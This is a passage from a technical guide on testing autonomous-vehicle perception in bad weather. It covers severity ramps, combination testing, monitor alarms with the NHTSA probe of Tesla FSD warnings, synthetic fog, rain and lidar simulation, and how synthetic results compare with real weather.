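| Brightening | 100 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Darkening | 98.8 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Average | 71.9 | 43.5 | 43.0 | 39.6 |

Faster R-CNN, an older design that first proposes regions and then classifies them, tolerated the highest severity in every condition. The two YOLO versions, which do both in one pass for speed, differ by half a point on average. That difference is not meaningful with 100 images and a typical spread of about 25 points between images. The 100 for brightening is the top of the tool's range. The detector never failed within that range, so its failure point is unknown.

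The 70 per cent average failure point in fog is far too high for a safety limit, because many images fail well before it. Pettersen and Zhu read it as the boundary above which Faster R-CNN can be expected to fail, but they also suggest using the standard deviation to set thresholds. In fog, the standard deviation was 18.4 points. If the failure points roughly follow a bell curve, half of the images have failed by 70 per cent strength and one in twenty by about 40, so requiring 95 per cent of images to pass would put the limit near 40.

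The percentages also have no physical meaning yet. Pettersen and Zhu write that strength must be mapped to visibility for fog and to millimetres per hour for rain before the thresholds are useful in practice. Their curves show that such a mapping may not exist for every tool. In snow, the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5 per cent strength and then climbed back. In rain, it fell in sudden steps at about 40 and 60 per cent. Pettersen and Zhu attribute these changes to the tool because all the detectors reacted at the same points. The low scores for snow in the table may be partly due to that initial drop.

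### What weather training did to the score

Pettersen and Zhu then used the score to check whether training on bad weather helps. They tested four successive cone detectors from a student racing team at Oxford Brookes University on 100 images of race tracks. The baseline, which had no weather training, averaged 83.9 per cent over the seven conditions. The next version, trained on artificial images of all seven, averaged 89.6. Two later versions, one trained further on artificial images of bad conditions and the other on natural ones, scored slightly lower but still above the baseline.

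The score rose from 65 to 92.5 per cent in sun flare, but by only 2 to 5 points in rain and darkness. In snow, the best of the later versions scored 69.7 per cent, below the baseline's 72.4, although their training included snow. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that such training has diminishing returns and that "forgetting", in which a network loses some of its earlier abilities as it trains on new examples, may play a part.

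The four detectors clearly show diminishing returns, but the evidence for forgetting is weaker. For two of the three retrained versions, the team also added images of orange cones, so weather was not the only thing that changed, and small declines between single versions can come from chance in training. Even so, teams should repeat the ramps for all conditions after every retraining, including conditions that the new data did not target.

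### When errors do not rise steadily

Narrowing an interval of severity levels to find the failure point works only if the component passes everywhere below that point and fails everywhere above it. Pettersen and Zhu call this monotonicity and say it is unclear whether object detectors have it, so they raised the severity step by step from zero for each image. With 40 steps above zero, that takes up to 40 runs per image, whereas halving the interval would take about six.

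For physical reasons, errors can rise, fall and rise again as conditions worsen. Light drizzle may be too weak to trigger the wipers and so leave more water on the windscreen than moderate rain does. At dusk, the detector may do worst just before the headlights switch on. In fog, a pedestrian detector might fail at a visibility of 300 metres, where the car still drives without fog lamps, but pass at 200 metres with the lamps on. Tests at 400, 200 and 100 metres would miss the failure at 300. If bisecting between 200 and 100 metres then put the threshold at 140, the team would wrongly declare all visibilities above 140 metres safe.

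The first failure coefficient has the opposite weakness. If an image fails at 2.5 per cent strength because of a quirk but passes from 5 to 80 per cent, its coefficient is still 2.5 per cent. This is cautious, but it can make a detector with one isolated flaw look worse than one that fails from 30 per cent upwards.

A safer procedure first tests ten or twenty levels across the whole severity range, including levels on both sides of any point where the car changes its own behaviour, such as switching on its lamps or wipers. The team plots the pass rate against severity and finds every point where the curve crosses the requirement. It then tests more levels around the mildest crossing to locate it more precisely, and adds a few randomly chosen levels on the side it believes to be safe. Pass rates over many scenes also tend to vary more smoothly with severity than results on a single image,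 because irregularities in different images' results rarely occur at the same level. This procedure can still miss a weak spot narrower than the gaps between the levels.

### Combinations

A ramp changes one condition at a time, but failures often come from two conditions combined. The pedestrian detector passed at a visibility of 140 metres on a wet road. On packed snow, the car needs 56 metres to react and stop instead of 27, so the visibility it needs rises to nearly 300 metres. The example winter domain in the previous section allowed packed snow with a visibility of 200 metres. A car could pass a fog ramp on a wet road and a braking test on snow in clear air, and still be unable to stop for a pedestrian inside that domain.

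Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Six factors, such as fog, rain, light, friction, wind and traffic, at four levels each make 4⁶ = 4,096 cases. Pairwise testing needs far fewer, because it only requires every level of each factor to occur at least once with every level of each other factor. Six factors form 15 pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, so there are 240 combinations to cover. Each case covers 15 of them, so covering all 240 takes at least 16 cases, and 16 are enough only if no combination repeats. A set of 16 cases without repeats exists for five factors at four levels, but six factors need at least 19 cases.

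Pairwise testing cuts 4,096 cases to 19 and would have tested standing water on a 40 mph road. But it can miss failures that need three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet road and worn lane markings. Six factors with four levels each have 1,280 three-way combinations, and 19 cases can cover at most 380 of them, leaving at least 70 per cent untested. Covering them all takes 64 cases, and where a simulator makes extra cases easy to run, a team should probably run all 64.

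Covering every pair does not guarantee finding the failures that pairs cause. Many pairs occur in only one case, and a component that fails one time in five will usually pass a single run. A very severe level can also hide the effects of the other factors. If the detector always fails at a visibility of 50 metres, every case with that visibility fails, and the team learns nothing about the other five factors in it. The levels used in combinations should therefore be milder than the point at which each condition causes failure on its own. A case with an impossible pair, such as heavy snowfall and a dry road, cannot run, so its 14 other pairs go untested unless the team moves them to other cases.

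Such a set also gives every combination equal weight, however rarely it occurs. The team weights the conditions by frequency later, when it judges whether it has tested enough.

### Testing the monitor on the same ramp

A car that cannot detect pedestrians in thick fog may still be safe if it stops or calls for help when it needs to. The signal to do so comes from a monitor, a function that watches the component or its inputs and raises an alarm when conditions go beyond what the component can handle. The team can test the monitor on the severity ramp it has already built by recording, at each level, how often the component meets its requirement and how often the monitor raises the alarm.

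Every scene then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the component fails and whether the alarm sounds. The miss rate is the share of scenes where the component fails without an alarm, out of all scenes where it fails. The false alarm rate is the share of scenes with an alarm, out of all scenes the component handles. The team has to judge the alarm by the component's performance rather than by the weather, since a monitor that recognises fog perfectly may still give no alarm in the glare or dust that makes the detector fail. A monitor that uses the same camera as the detector also loses the same information, so misses may be most common where the detector is worst.

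False alarms are best measured per hour of driving, because that is how a driver experiences them. At ten images a second, even a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 images comes to 3.6 an hour if the errors are independent, and drivers soon ignore an alarm that sounds so often. Long recordings of ordinary driving give a better estimate of the hourly rate than the ramp, which consists mostly of bad weather.

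An alarm that sounds before the component fails can still be too late for the driver to act, and measuring the warning time requires a test in which severity increases over time. Suppose a car on a motorway travels at 25 metres per second into a fog bank, and visibility falls steadily from 500 to 100 metres over 400 metres of road, which takes 16 seconds. The alarm sounds after 10 seconds, at a visibility of 250 metres, and the component fails after 12 seconds, at 200 metres, so the lead time is 2 seconds. If the driver needs 4 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, the alarm has to sound when visibility is still 300 metres.

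If the same drop in visibility happens over 100 metres of road, it takes 4 seconds and the lead time shrinks to half a second. To give 4 seconds of warning, the alarm would have to sound at a visibility of 600 metres, before the car reaches the fog bank, and it would then also sound in every light haze. No threshold can both give 4 seconds of warning and avoid alarms in light haze. The car has to slow down, look further ahead by some other means, or stay off roads where fog forms in dense patches. Glare gives even less warning, because it does not build up gradually when a car leaves a tunnel towards a low sun.

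The tester should run gradual and sudden versions of each condition, and record when the obstruction came into view, when the monitor detected it, when the alert reached the driver and when the component stopped meeting its requirement. The lead time is the gap between the alert and the failure. The shortest lead times matter more than the average, since an average of 6 seconds can include cases with no lead time.

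### Tesla's low-visibility warnings

The US road-safety regulator NHTSA is examining an alarm of this kind in about 3.2 million Tesla vehicles. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone to perceive the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", which should detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

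NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, lists nine incidents, one of them fatal, and six more to examine. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers revealed more crashes, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

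These crashes show that the warning can come too late or not at all. They aren't enough to calculate a miss rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD warned the driver in time in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA believes such crashes may also be under-reported, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

Tesla started work on an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to the regulator. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time. Checking a newer version against known crashes is a sensible first test of a repair, but "might have affected" is a weak result, and Tesla did not claim even that for the other six incidents.

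Tesla has publicly defended its reliance on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that vision had become so good that radar added more noise than signal, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In the document that closed its preliminary evaluation, NHTSA notes Tesla's April 2025 claim that a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update to the warning system or which cars had it. Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters when the agency upgraded the case.

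On 2 July 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several cover measurements that would belong in a test plan for a monitor. NHTSA asks for the time from when an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert until the system disengages. It asks for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the threshold that triggers the alarm. It also asks how far the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with physical parameters such as visibility where Tesla has them.

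A warning also has to get the driver's attention, and NHTSA is asking about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is looking away may begin reacting to a silent alert long after it appears on the screen. The agency also asks Tesla whether its public statements match what the system can do. One of these is Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA has also demanded all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks is relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

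Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on Tesla's tests, driver alerts and the details of each crash. Answers to the questions about timing and about counts of false and missed alarms were still due on 12 August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) treated the investigation as open and listed no recall from it.

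Tesla has meanwhile kept changing FSD, the system under investigation. On 21 November 2026 it began releasing version 15 to a first group of users, promising better speed handling in bad weather, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). According to the release notes, the new version also monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving profiles. If drivers look away more often as a result, they will need earlier warnings, and a lead time that Tesla measured with attentive drivers on an older version would no longer be enough.

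## Adding synthetic weather and sensor faults to recorded data

The fog ramp in the previous section needed the same 1,000 scenes at every visibility. No team can record such a set on a road, because the traffic and the light change before the fog does. A team can instead add fog by computer to clear-weather recordings and keep their labels. Real fog recordings are also scarce. The Foggy Driving dataset, described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), has only 101 real street images.

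Tests that add synthetic weather to recorded data are open-loop, and their results apply to real fog only as far as the added fog resembles it. The simplest methods need only the image, but those that model the physics more closely also need distances, drop sizes or the properties of a laser pulse.

### Image filters

A blur filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and a noise filter adds a random number to each pixel. A snow filter scatters white specks over an empty layer, smears them in one direction to imitate falling, and adds the layer to the image. Most filters take a few milliseconds per image, but zoom blur was too slow for the simulators used by Lambertenghi and colleagues.

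In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich turned such filters into a standard test, ImageNet-C. They altered the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a photo collection for testing image classifiers, with 15 corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital effects: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

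Each corruption has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. The error score for corruption c compares a network with AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

The mean corruption error compares a network's error rates with AlexNet's on 15 types of image corruption. For each type, it divides the sum of the network's error rates across severities by the sum of AlexNet's, then averages the 15 results. If a network misclassifies 40 per cent of the images with a given corruption and AlexNet misclassifies 80 per cent, the network scores 50 per cent for that corruption. Dividing by AlexNet's error stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but good results on JPEG compression can still mask a failure in fog.

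*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) therefore also reports a network's worst result over the 15 corruptions. It uses only severity level 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong.

Later benchmarks moved from classifying photographs to driving tasks. Michaelis and colleagues applied the 15 corruptions to object detection datasets, including Cityscapes, which covers city driving. 3D-Corruptions-AD (2023) and MultiCorrupt (2024) alter both camera and lidar data and add faults that a photo test can't include, such as misaligned sensors. Robo3D (2023) alters lidar scans, and RoboDepth alters the images that networks use to estimate distance.

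A team can at least check that a filter's severity levels occur in real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, measures two appearance statistics for rain and two for snow on real photographs, and requires every synthetic level to fall between the 10th and 90th percentile of the real values. According to the paper, passing this check does not show that models rank the same in real weather as in synthetic weather.

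Teams should also archive the exact version of the tool they used. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) found that only five of 28 open-source robustness projects were still active in January 2026, though most of those tools generate deliberate attacks rather than weather.

### Fog from distance

Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a realistic tool needs the distance d to whatever each pixel shows. It then calculates the foggy pixel as

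I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

The equation I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd), adds fog to a clear image. I is the foggy pixel, J is the same pixel in the clear image, and t is the share of its light that gets through the fog over distance d. A is the airlight, the daylight that the droplets scatter into the camera, and β is the extinction coefficient, about 3 divided by the visibility. Foggy Cityscapes, the best-known set of synthetic fog images, uses this equation, as does Clear2Fog, the tool that Mohamed and Huang (2026) present in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*.

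At a visibility of 50 metres, the attenuation coefficient β is 0.06 per metre, so the transmittance t for an object 30 metres away is e^(−1.8), or about 0.17. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the wall behind it 0.4 and the airlight 0.8. In the fog, the coat brightens to about 0.68 and the wall to about 0.73. The difference between them shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.05, or from 77 to 13 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image.

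This calculation applies an equation for light directly to image file values, which are not proportional to light because cameras compress the bright tones. Tools can easily make the same error. If a tool converts the file values to light intensity (with the usual exponent of 2.2), adds the fog and converts back, the coat and the wall differ by only 3 or 4 grey levels. Skipping the conversion makes a dark pedestrian far too easy to see.

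The distances come from a lidar or from a network that estimates them. Mohamed and Huang compared two networks on street scenes, up to 120 metres from the car. The first fills the gaps between lidar points and had a root-mean-square error of 1.9 metres. The second uses only the image and had an error of 3.9 metres. They still chose the second, because the first placed parts of the sky 40 to 50 metres away. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, sky at 45 metres would keep a quarter of its blue, while sky two kilometres away would keep none. The second network also took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 25.7 for the first. On one graphics card, their 270,000 training images would take about three and a half days with the second network and 80 with the first.

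The less accurate distances still affect the nearby objects that matter most. The chosen network's distance estimates were off by an average of 15 per cent. If it places a pedestrian 30 metres away at 25.5 metres, t rises from 0.17 to 0.22 and the pedestrian keeps about 30 per cent too much contrast.

The tool also needs a value for the airlight. Sampling it from a clear sky tints the fog blue, whereas real fog droplets are large enough to scatter all colours about equally. Mohamed and Huang analysed more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog and limited the airlight to neutral greys with a brightness of 0.64 to 0.86. The method fails at night because the light in the fog comes from headlamps and street lamps, and a single airlight value cannot reproduce the glow around them.

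Mohamed and Huang kept the boxes from the clear images as labels. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a car 150 metres away keeps about 1/8,000 of its contrast, less than one grey level. Its box remains in the labels, so the detector is marked as missing a car that nobody could see. The team should report such objects separately, or score only the distances at which the vehicle has to react.

Synthetic fog that looks more realistic to people does not necessarily train better detectors. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 volunteers 20 pairs of foggy images, each with one image from Clear2Fog and one from an older dataset, Multifog KITTI. The volunteers judged Clear2Fog more realistic in 93 per cent of the 440 comparisons. Mohamed and Huang then trained detectors on each kind of fog, using the same distance estimates, and refined them on real foggy images. They measured mean average precision,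 which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Detectors trained on the older method's fog scored 0.279 and those trained on Clear2Fog scored 0.272, a difference well within the spread between training runs.

### Rain in camera images

A physical rain renderer needs the distances as well, and the sizes of the drops. A classic formula by Marshall and Palmer gives the number of drops per cubic metre, for each millimetre of diameter D, at a rainfall of R millimetres per hour:

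N(D) = 8,000·e^(−ΛD), with Λ = 4.1·R^(−0.21)

In rain falling at 25 millimetres per hour, a cubic metre of air contains about 480 drops larger than a millimetre, compared with about 65 at 2 millimetres per hour. The renderer scatters drops of these sizes through the space in front of the camera, moves each one during the exposure, and leaves out those behind solid objects. A 2-millimetre drop falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so it leaves a streak 6.5 centimetres long in a 10-millisecond exposure. Five metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this streak is 13 pixels long but less than half a pixel wide, so it is faint.

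Filters that draw bold white lines across the whole picture exaggerate the falling rain and usually leave out the water on the road and the windscreen. Better renderers place drops on a virtual windscreen and trace the light through them.

### Lidar: lost returns and false ones

A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so at a visibility of 50 metres, the echo from an object 30 metres away has about 3% (e^(−3.6)) of its clear-air strength, if the fog weakens the laser as much as it weakens visible light.

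Whether the lidar still detects the object depends on how far the clear-air echo exceeds the minimum detectable signal. An echo weakens with the square of the distance even without fog. A lidar that can just detect a dark car at 200 metres in clear air receives 44 times the minimum signal from the same car at 30 metres. The fog divides this by 37, so the car is barely detectable at 30 metres and undetectable at 35. A tool that only deletes a random share of the points would not reproduce this sharp limit.

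Fog also produces its own echoes. Clear2Fog uses a model by Hahner and colleagues that calculates two echoes for every point in the clear scan, a weakened one from the object and a combined one from all the droplets along the beam. If the object's echo is stronger, the point stays in place with a lower intensity. If the fog's echo is stronger, the model moves the point to the distance where that echo peaks, close to the sensor, which creates a phantom obstacle. This takes a lot of computation. A lighter model by Bijelic and colleagues weakens the echoes and applies a noise floor, but they designed it to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre fog chamber. Keeping only the strongest echo would misrepresent lidars that report two or more per pulse.

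For rain, *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) uses a model that fills the lidar's field of view with randomly placed drops of realistic sizes. Because a laser beam widens as it travels, the model represents each beam as a narrow cone of rays. It keeps, alters or deletes each point depending on the share of rays that hit drops, then adjusts the intensity using measurements. According to the overview in *WILD SAM* (2026), snow models similarly calculate how much of each beam the flakes block. The overview also lists LISA, which simulates rain, snow and fog by combining random sampling with the theory of how small spheres scatter light.

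Newer tools learn part of the weather's effect from real scans. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines a physical model with a generative network and reports intensities close to the real ones. *WeatherGen* (2025) generates rain, snow and fog with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a scan step by step. Real data remain valuable for training, though. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), generated snow improved a detector's robustness, especially when combined with real snow scans.

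Most physical simulators model only the snow in the air, so they can be wrong about whether snowy conditions raise or lower detection accuracy. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, ran five lidar detectors on real winter recordings from Michigan and Canada, sorted by the number of points that came from snowflakes. Accuracy rose as the snow got heavier in both datasets, although they had expected it to fall. Filtering out the flakes raised accuracy by an average of 6.7 per cent in the Michigan data, so the flakes did lower accuracy, but the upward trend remained.

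Cars in the heavy-snow frames returned more points. Yang and Bos suggest that a layer of snow makes a car larger and scatters the laser light in all directions, whereas clean paint reflects much of it away like a mirror. They have not yet tested this physically. The heavy-snow frames may also come from a few days and streets where the cars were easy to detect. Either way, a simulator that adds only falling snowflakes cannot reproduce the trend.

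### Why radar needs its own model

A car radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost undisturbed. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a radar signal loses only a few per cent of its power travelling to an object 30 metres away and back, while a laser pulse loses 97 per cent. Large raindrops are close to the wavelength in size and weaken the signal more. At 25 millimetres of rain per hour, the signal loses roughly 40 per cent of its power over 100 metres and back, and the rain also produces its own echoes. Water or wet snow on the radar's cover can weaken the signal much more than that.

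A lidar fog model should therefore not alter radar data. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied one to both, placing Robo3D's fog droplets around its lidar and its radars. In its real fog recordings, the detection scores from two radars were low, at 9.0 and 2.7 per cent, against 32.6 and 25.1 per cent in light snow. Fog can hardly explain such a difference, which probably comes from the traffic or the distances in the foggy scenes.

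### Generative editing

An image-editing model edits a clear photograph to follow an instruction such as "add heavy rain with wet road surfaces". It can produce reflections, slush and lit windows, which filters and fog equations do not.

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compares four such models from 2025 with two popular filter libraries. The researchers turned 40 clear-day photographs into fog, rain, snow and night scenes, and three vision-language models judged whether each result looked real and left the rest of the scene unchanged. Of the images from the best generator, Alibaba's Qwen, 95 per cent passed, compared with 26 per cent from the better filter library. The libraries did far better on fog, where 62 and 64 per cent of their images passed. Only 92 per cent of real snow photographs passed,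 perhaps because light snowfall is hard to see, so a score near 95 per cent is about as high as this test can go.

Ruck and colleagues work for Advai, a company that tests AI systems. They did not have people check the judges and ran no detector on the images, so the study shows how real the images look to other AI models. Google's Gemini accepted 99 per cent of the real photographs but only 44 per cent of the edited ones, while the other two judges accepted over 70 per cent of the edited ones. Gemini may have reacted to traces of editing that the others missed, and a detector might react to them as well.

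An image generator redraws the whole picture and may remove a cyclist, move a kerb or turn a van into a lorry. The original labels are then wrong, and the detector's correct answers count as errors. When the judges rejected images from OpenAI's and Qwen's generators, it was mostly for changed content alone (74 and 67 per cent of rejections). For one of the filter libraries, 98 per cent of rejections were only for an unrealistic look. The judges found changed content to be the only fault in about one in ten of all judgements of OpenAI's images and about one in 30 of Qwen's. These rates are too high for a team to use the images as a test set without checking them.

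The team can compare every labelled object in the edited image with the original, by hand or with a second detector, and discard images where an object has changed. It can also put the original objects back into the edited image, but they then lack the weather effects. As a control, the team can have the generator reproduce the clear photograph without changing the weather, then run the detector on the result. Any loss of accuracy there comes from the editing.

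Even when an edit is faultless, "heavy snow" in the instruction doesn't correspond to a snowfall rate in millimetres per hour, so the team can't use such edits to raise severity in measured steps. The edit also changes only the camera image, so a lidar scan of the same scene still shows a dry summer street.

### Sensor faults

Sensor faults occur in any weather, and some are easy to imitate, but where a tool inserts a fault matters as much as the fault itself. A camera's software repairs single dead pixels by copying from their neighbours, and compression smears whatever remains. A team that adds dead pixels to finished images therefore tests a defect the detector would seldom receive. If raw sensor data are available, the team should add the fault to those data. Otherwise, it can concentrate on defects that survive the processing, such as a dead row.

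Dirt sits too close to the lens to be in focus, so a tool should draw it as a soft-edged patch that stays in the same place while the scene moves behind it. Its position matters more than its size. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 40 metres away is about 42 pixels high in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so a smear 60 pixels across can hide the whole person while covering well under 1 per cent of the image. A water drop acts as a small lens and shows a blurred, upside-down copy of the scene. In *Worsening Perception*, Fursa, Fandi and colleagues (2022) added drops and fading light to the camera images of an autonomous racing car, aiming to reproduce the effect on its perception rather than the look of the image. That is a sound aim, provided the team has measured the effect of real drops.

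When a frame is lost, the software may receive nothing, a black image, or a copy of the previous frame. The copy is the most dangerous because it looks normal. At 20 metres per second and ten frames a second, a car travels 10 metres with an old picture of the road if five frames are repeated. Testing a detector that processes each image separately can't reveal the problem, so the team has to test the tracker or the whole driving system.

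To imitate a misaligned lidar, the tool rotates or shifts all its points and leaves the stored calibration unchanged. At a distance of 40 metres, one degree of rotation moves a point by 70 centimetres, more than the width of a pedestrian. If the lidar and the camera record a tenth of a second apart, the positions of a car crossing at 10 metres per second differ by a metre in the two sensors' data. The team should test this timing offset both with correct time stamps, which allow the software to compensate, and with wrong ones.

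Misalignment between sensors only makes sense as a fault for a system that combines them, but Wang and colleagues also applied it to a detector that uses lidar alone. The detector scored 40 per cent on real recordings with misalignment and between 4 and 7 per cent on simulated ones. It had probably found the cars where the shifted points placed them, but the labels had not moved.

### How synthetic results compare with real weather

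Agnihotri and colleagues took segmentation networks, the same type of model as SegFormer, that were all trained on Cityscapes. They tested them on the 15 corruptions and on ACDC, a set of real street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the synthetic and real scores, which is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

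| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Networks that do well on synthetic snow usually do well on real snow too. For fog, the synthetic score accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation between networks on real images (the squared correlation). ImageNet-C's fog is a filter that spreads a cloudy texture over the picture without regard to distance, so fog computed from the equation, which accounts for distance, might predict real performance better. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, which suggests that some of these correlations merely reflect a tendency for networks that do well on one kind of image to do well on most others.

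The results for fog and night contradict Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the overall figure, that nobody needs to photograph real bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats that conclusion. A high correlation between synthetic and real scores also doesn't show that a pass mark set on synthetic data will work on real data. Suppose three networks score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on synthetic snow and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on real snow. The correlation is perfect, but with a pass mark of 0.35 all three pass the synthetic test and only the first passes the real one.

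Wang and colleagues measured such gaps. They recorded camera, lidar and radar data on about 700 kilometres of roads in Beijing in the winter of 2023–24, and altered some of their clear recordings with the public benchmark tools, Robo3D for the lidar and RoboDepth for the camera. The table gives the average precision, in per cent, of two detectors for cars that were trained only on clear recordings. The last column gives their scores on the altered recordings.

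| Sensor and condition | Real weather | 3D-Corruptions-AD | MultiCorrupt | Robo3D / RoboDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, light snow | 54.1 | 25.6 | 33.2 | 15.1 |
| Lidar, moderate snow | 58.2 | 22.7 | 33.2 | 18.6 |
| Lidar, fog | 37.6 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Camera, light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
| Camera, moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 16.4 |
| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 29.9 | 22.7 | 30.6 |

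The camera detector's scores in simulated light snow match the real ones fairly well, but its scores in simulated fog are about three to four times the real score. Two of the three tools make fog the easiest of the camera's three conditions, when in reality it was the hardest. A team using 3D-Corruptions-AD to choose a sensor for fog would prefer the camera, because the camera detector scores 29.9 and the lidar detector 24.4. In real fog, the lidar detector scored almost five times as high as the camera detector.

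The simulation tools don't cause all of this gap, because the real and simulated scenes come from different drives. The lidar score of 33.2 is identical to the second decimal in several other conditions, so it is probably the score on unaltered clear scans. If so, the detector did much better in real snow than in clear weather, and the cars in the snowy recordings must have been easier to detect, because of their distance, their number or perhaps the snow on them. Wang and colleagues also report that, for a detector trained on simulated data, one simulated fog gave exactly the same lidar accuracy as real fog. But the same figures appear as the results of a different experiment in the paper, so a copying error is likely.

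Mohamed and Huang tested whether training on synthetic fog helps detectors. A detector trained only on clear images lost noticeable accuracy on synthetic fog, but on 1,140 real foggy images it scored 0.065, slightly above the two detectors trained on synthetic fog (0.063 and 0.059). Choosing a detector by its accuracy on synthetic fog would therefore probably have led to the wrong choice. All three scores are very low, partly because the real images came from other countries and another camera, so they are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform in fog where the training images were taken.

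*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that average precision summarises a detector over all its confidence thresholds. It doesn't give the miss rate at the threshold a car uses. To compare synthetic with real fog for a safety decision, the team should use miss rates at that threshold, for objects of similar size and distance.

### Errors that recur

Many tools add snow to an image without accounting for distance. The flakes look the same in front of a car at 5 metres as in front of one at 80, although real snowfall hides the far car behind many more flakes. This makes the test too hard at close range and too easy further away, and the two errors can cancel out in the average score.

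Some tools add heavy rain but leave the road dry. Wet asphalt reflects headlamps and whole vehicles, and a detector may report the reflections as cars. A test with a dry road can't reveal these false detections. Similarly, a photograph from a sunny day keeps its hard shadows after a tool adds fog, so overcast recordings make better starting material.

If a tool alters each frame independently, rain and drops flicker, and a tracker can pass the test too easily. Suppose a drop on the lens hides a pedestrian in one frame out of five, and the tracker stops tracking an object after five misses in a row. If the tool places new random drops in every frame, the probability of missing the pedestrian in five given consecutive frames is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. A real drop can stay in place for seconds, which raises that probability to as much as 1 in 5. The tool should therefore place the drops once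 and move them from frame to frame. It should also use the same fog for every sensor on the vehicle.

### Which method for which question

| Question | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the component react badly to blur, noise or poor exposure? | Image filters | The severity levels have no physical unit |
| At what visibility does a camera detector fail by day? | Fog equation with a distance for every pixel | Depends on correct distances; fails at night |
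| At what visibility does a lidar detector fail? | Scattering model with echoes from both the object and the fog | Leaves out water and dirt on the sensor's cover |
| How does a system that combines camera and lidar cope with fog? | Both fog models, with one visibility and matching times | Errors in either model can favour one sensor |
| Does a snow-covered or wet street confuse the camera? | Generative editing, with a check of every labelled object | No severity ramp; the lidar data do not match |
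| Does the system tolerate a dirty lens, lost frames or misalignment? | Faults inserted into whole sequences, as early in the processing as possible | Shows the effect of a fault, but not how often it occurs |
| How does radar behave in heavy rain or with a wet cover? | Real recordings or physical tests | Lidar weather models do not apply to radar |
| Which of two detectors is better in real fog? | Real recordings, with synthetic fog only for a first selection | Real sets are small and come from few places |

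## Testing on real data from other places, seasons and sensors

Adding synthetic fog to a summer recording leaves the pedestrians' clothing and the movement of traffic unchanged. In a real winter, people wear dark, bulky coats, there are few cyclists, drivers leave longer gaps, and the camera exposes for longer because the light is weak. Other countries have different kerbs and signs, and another vehicle may have its camera mounted 20 centimetres higher.

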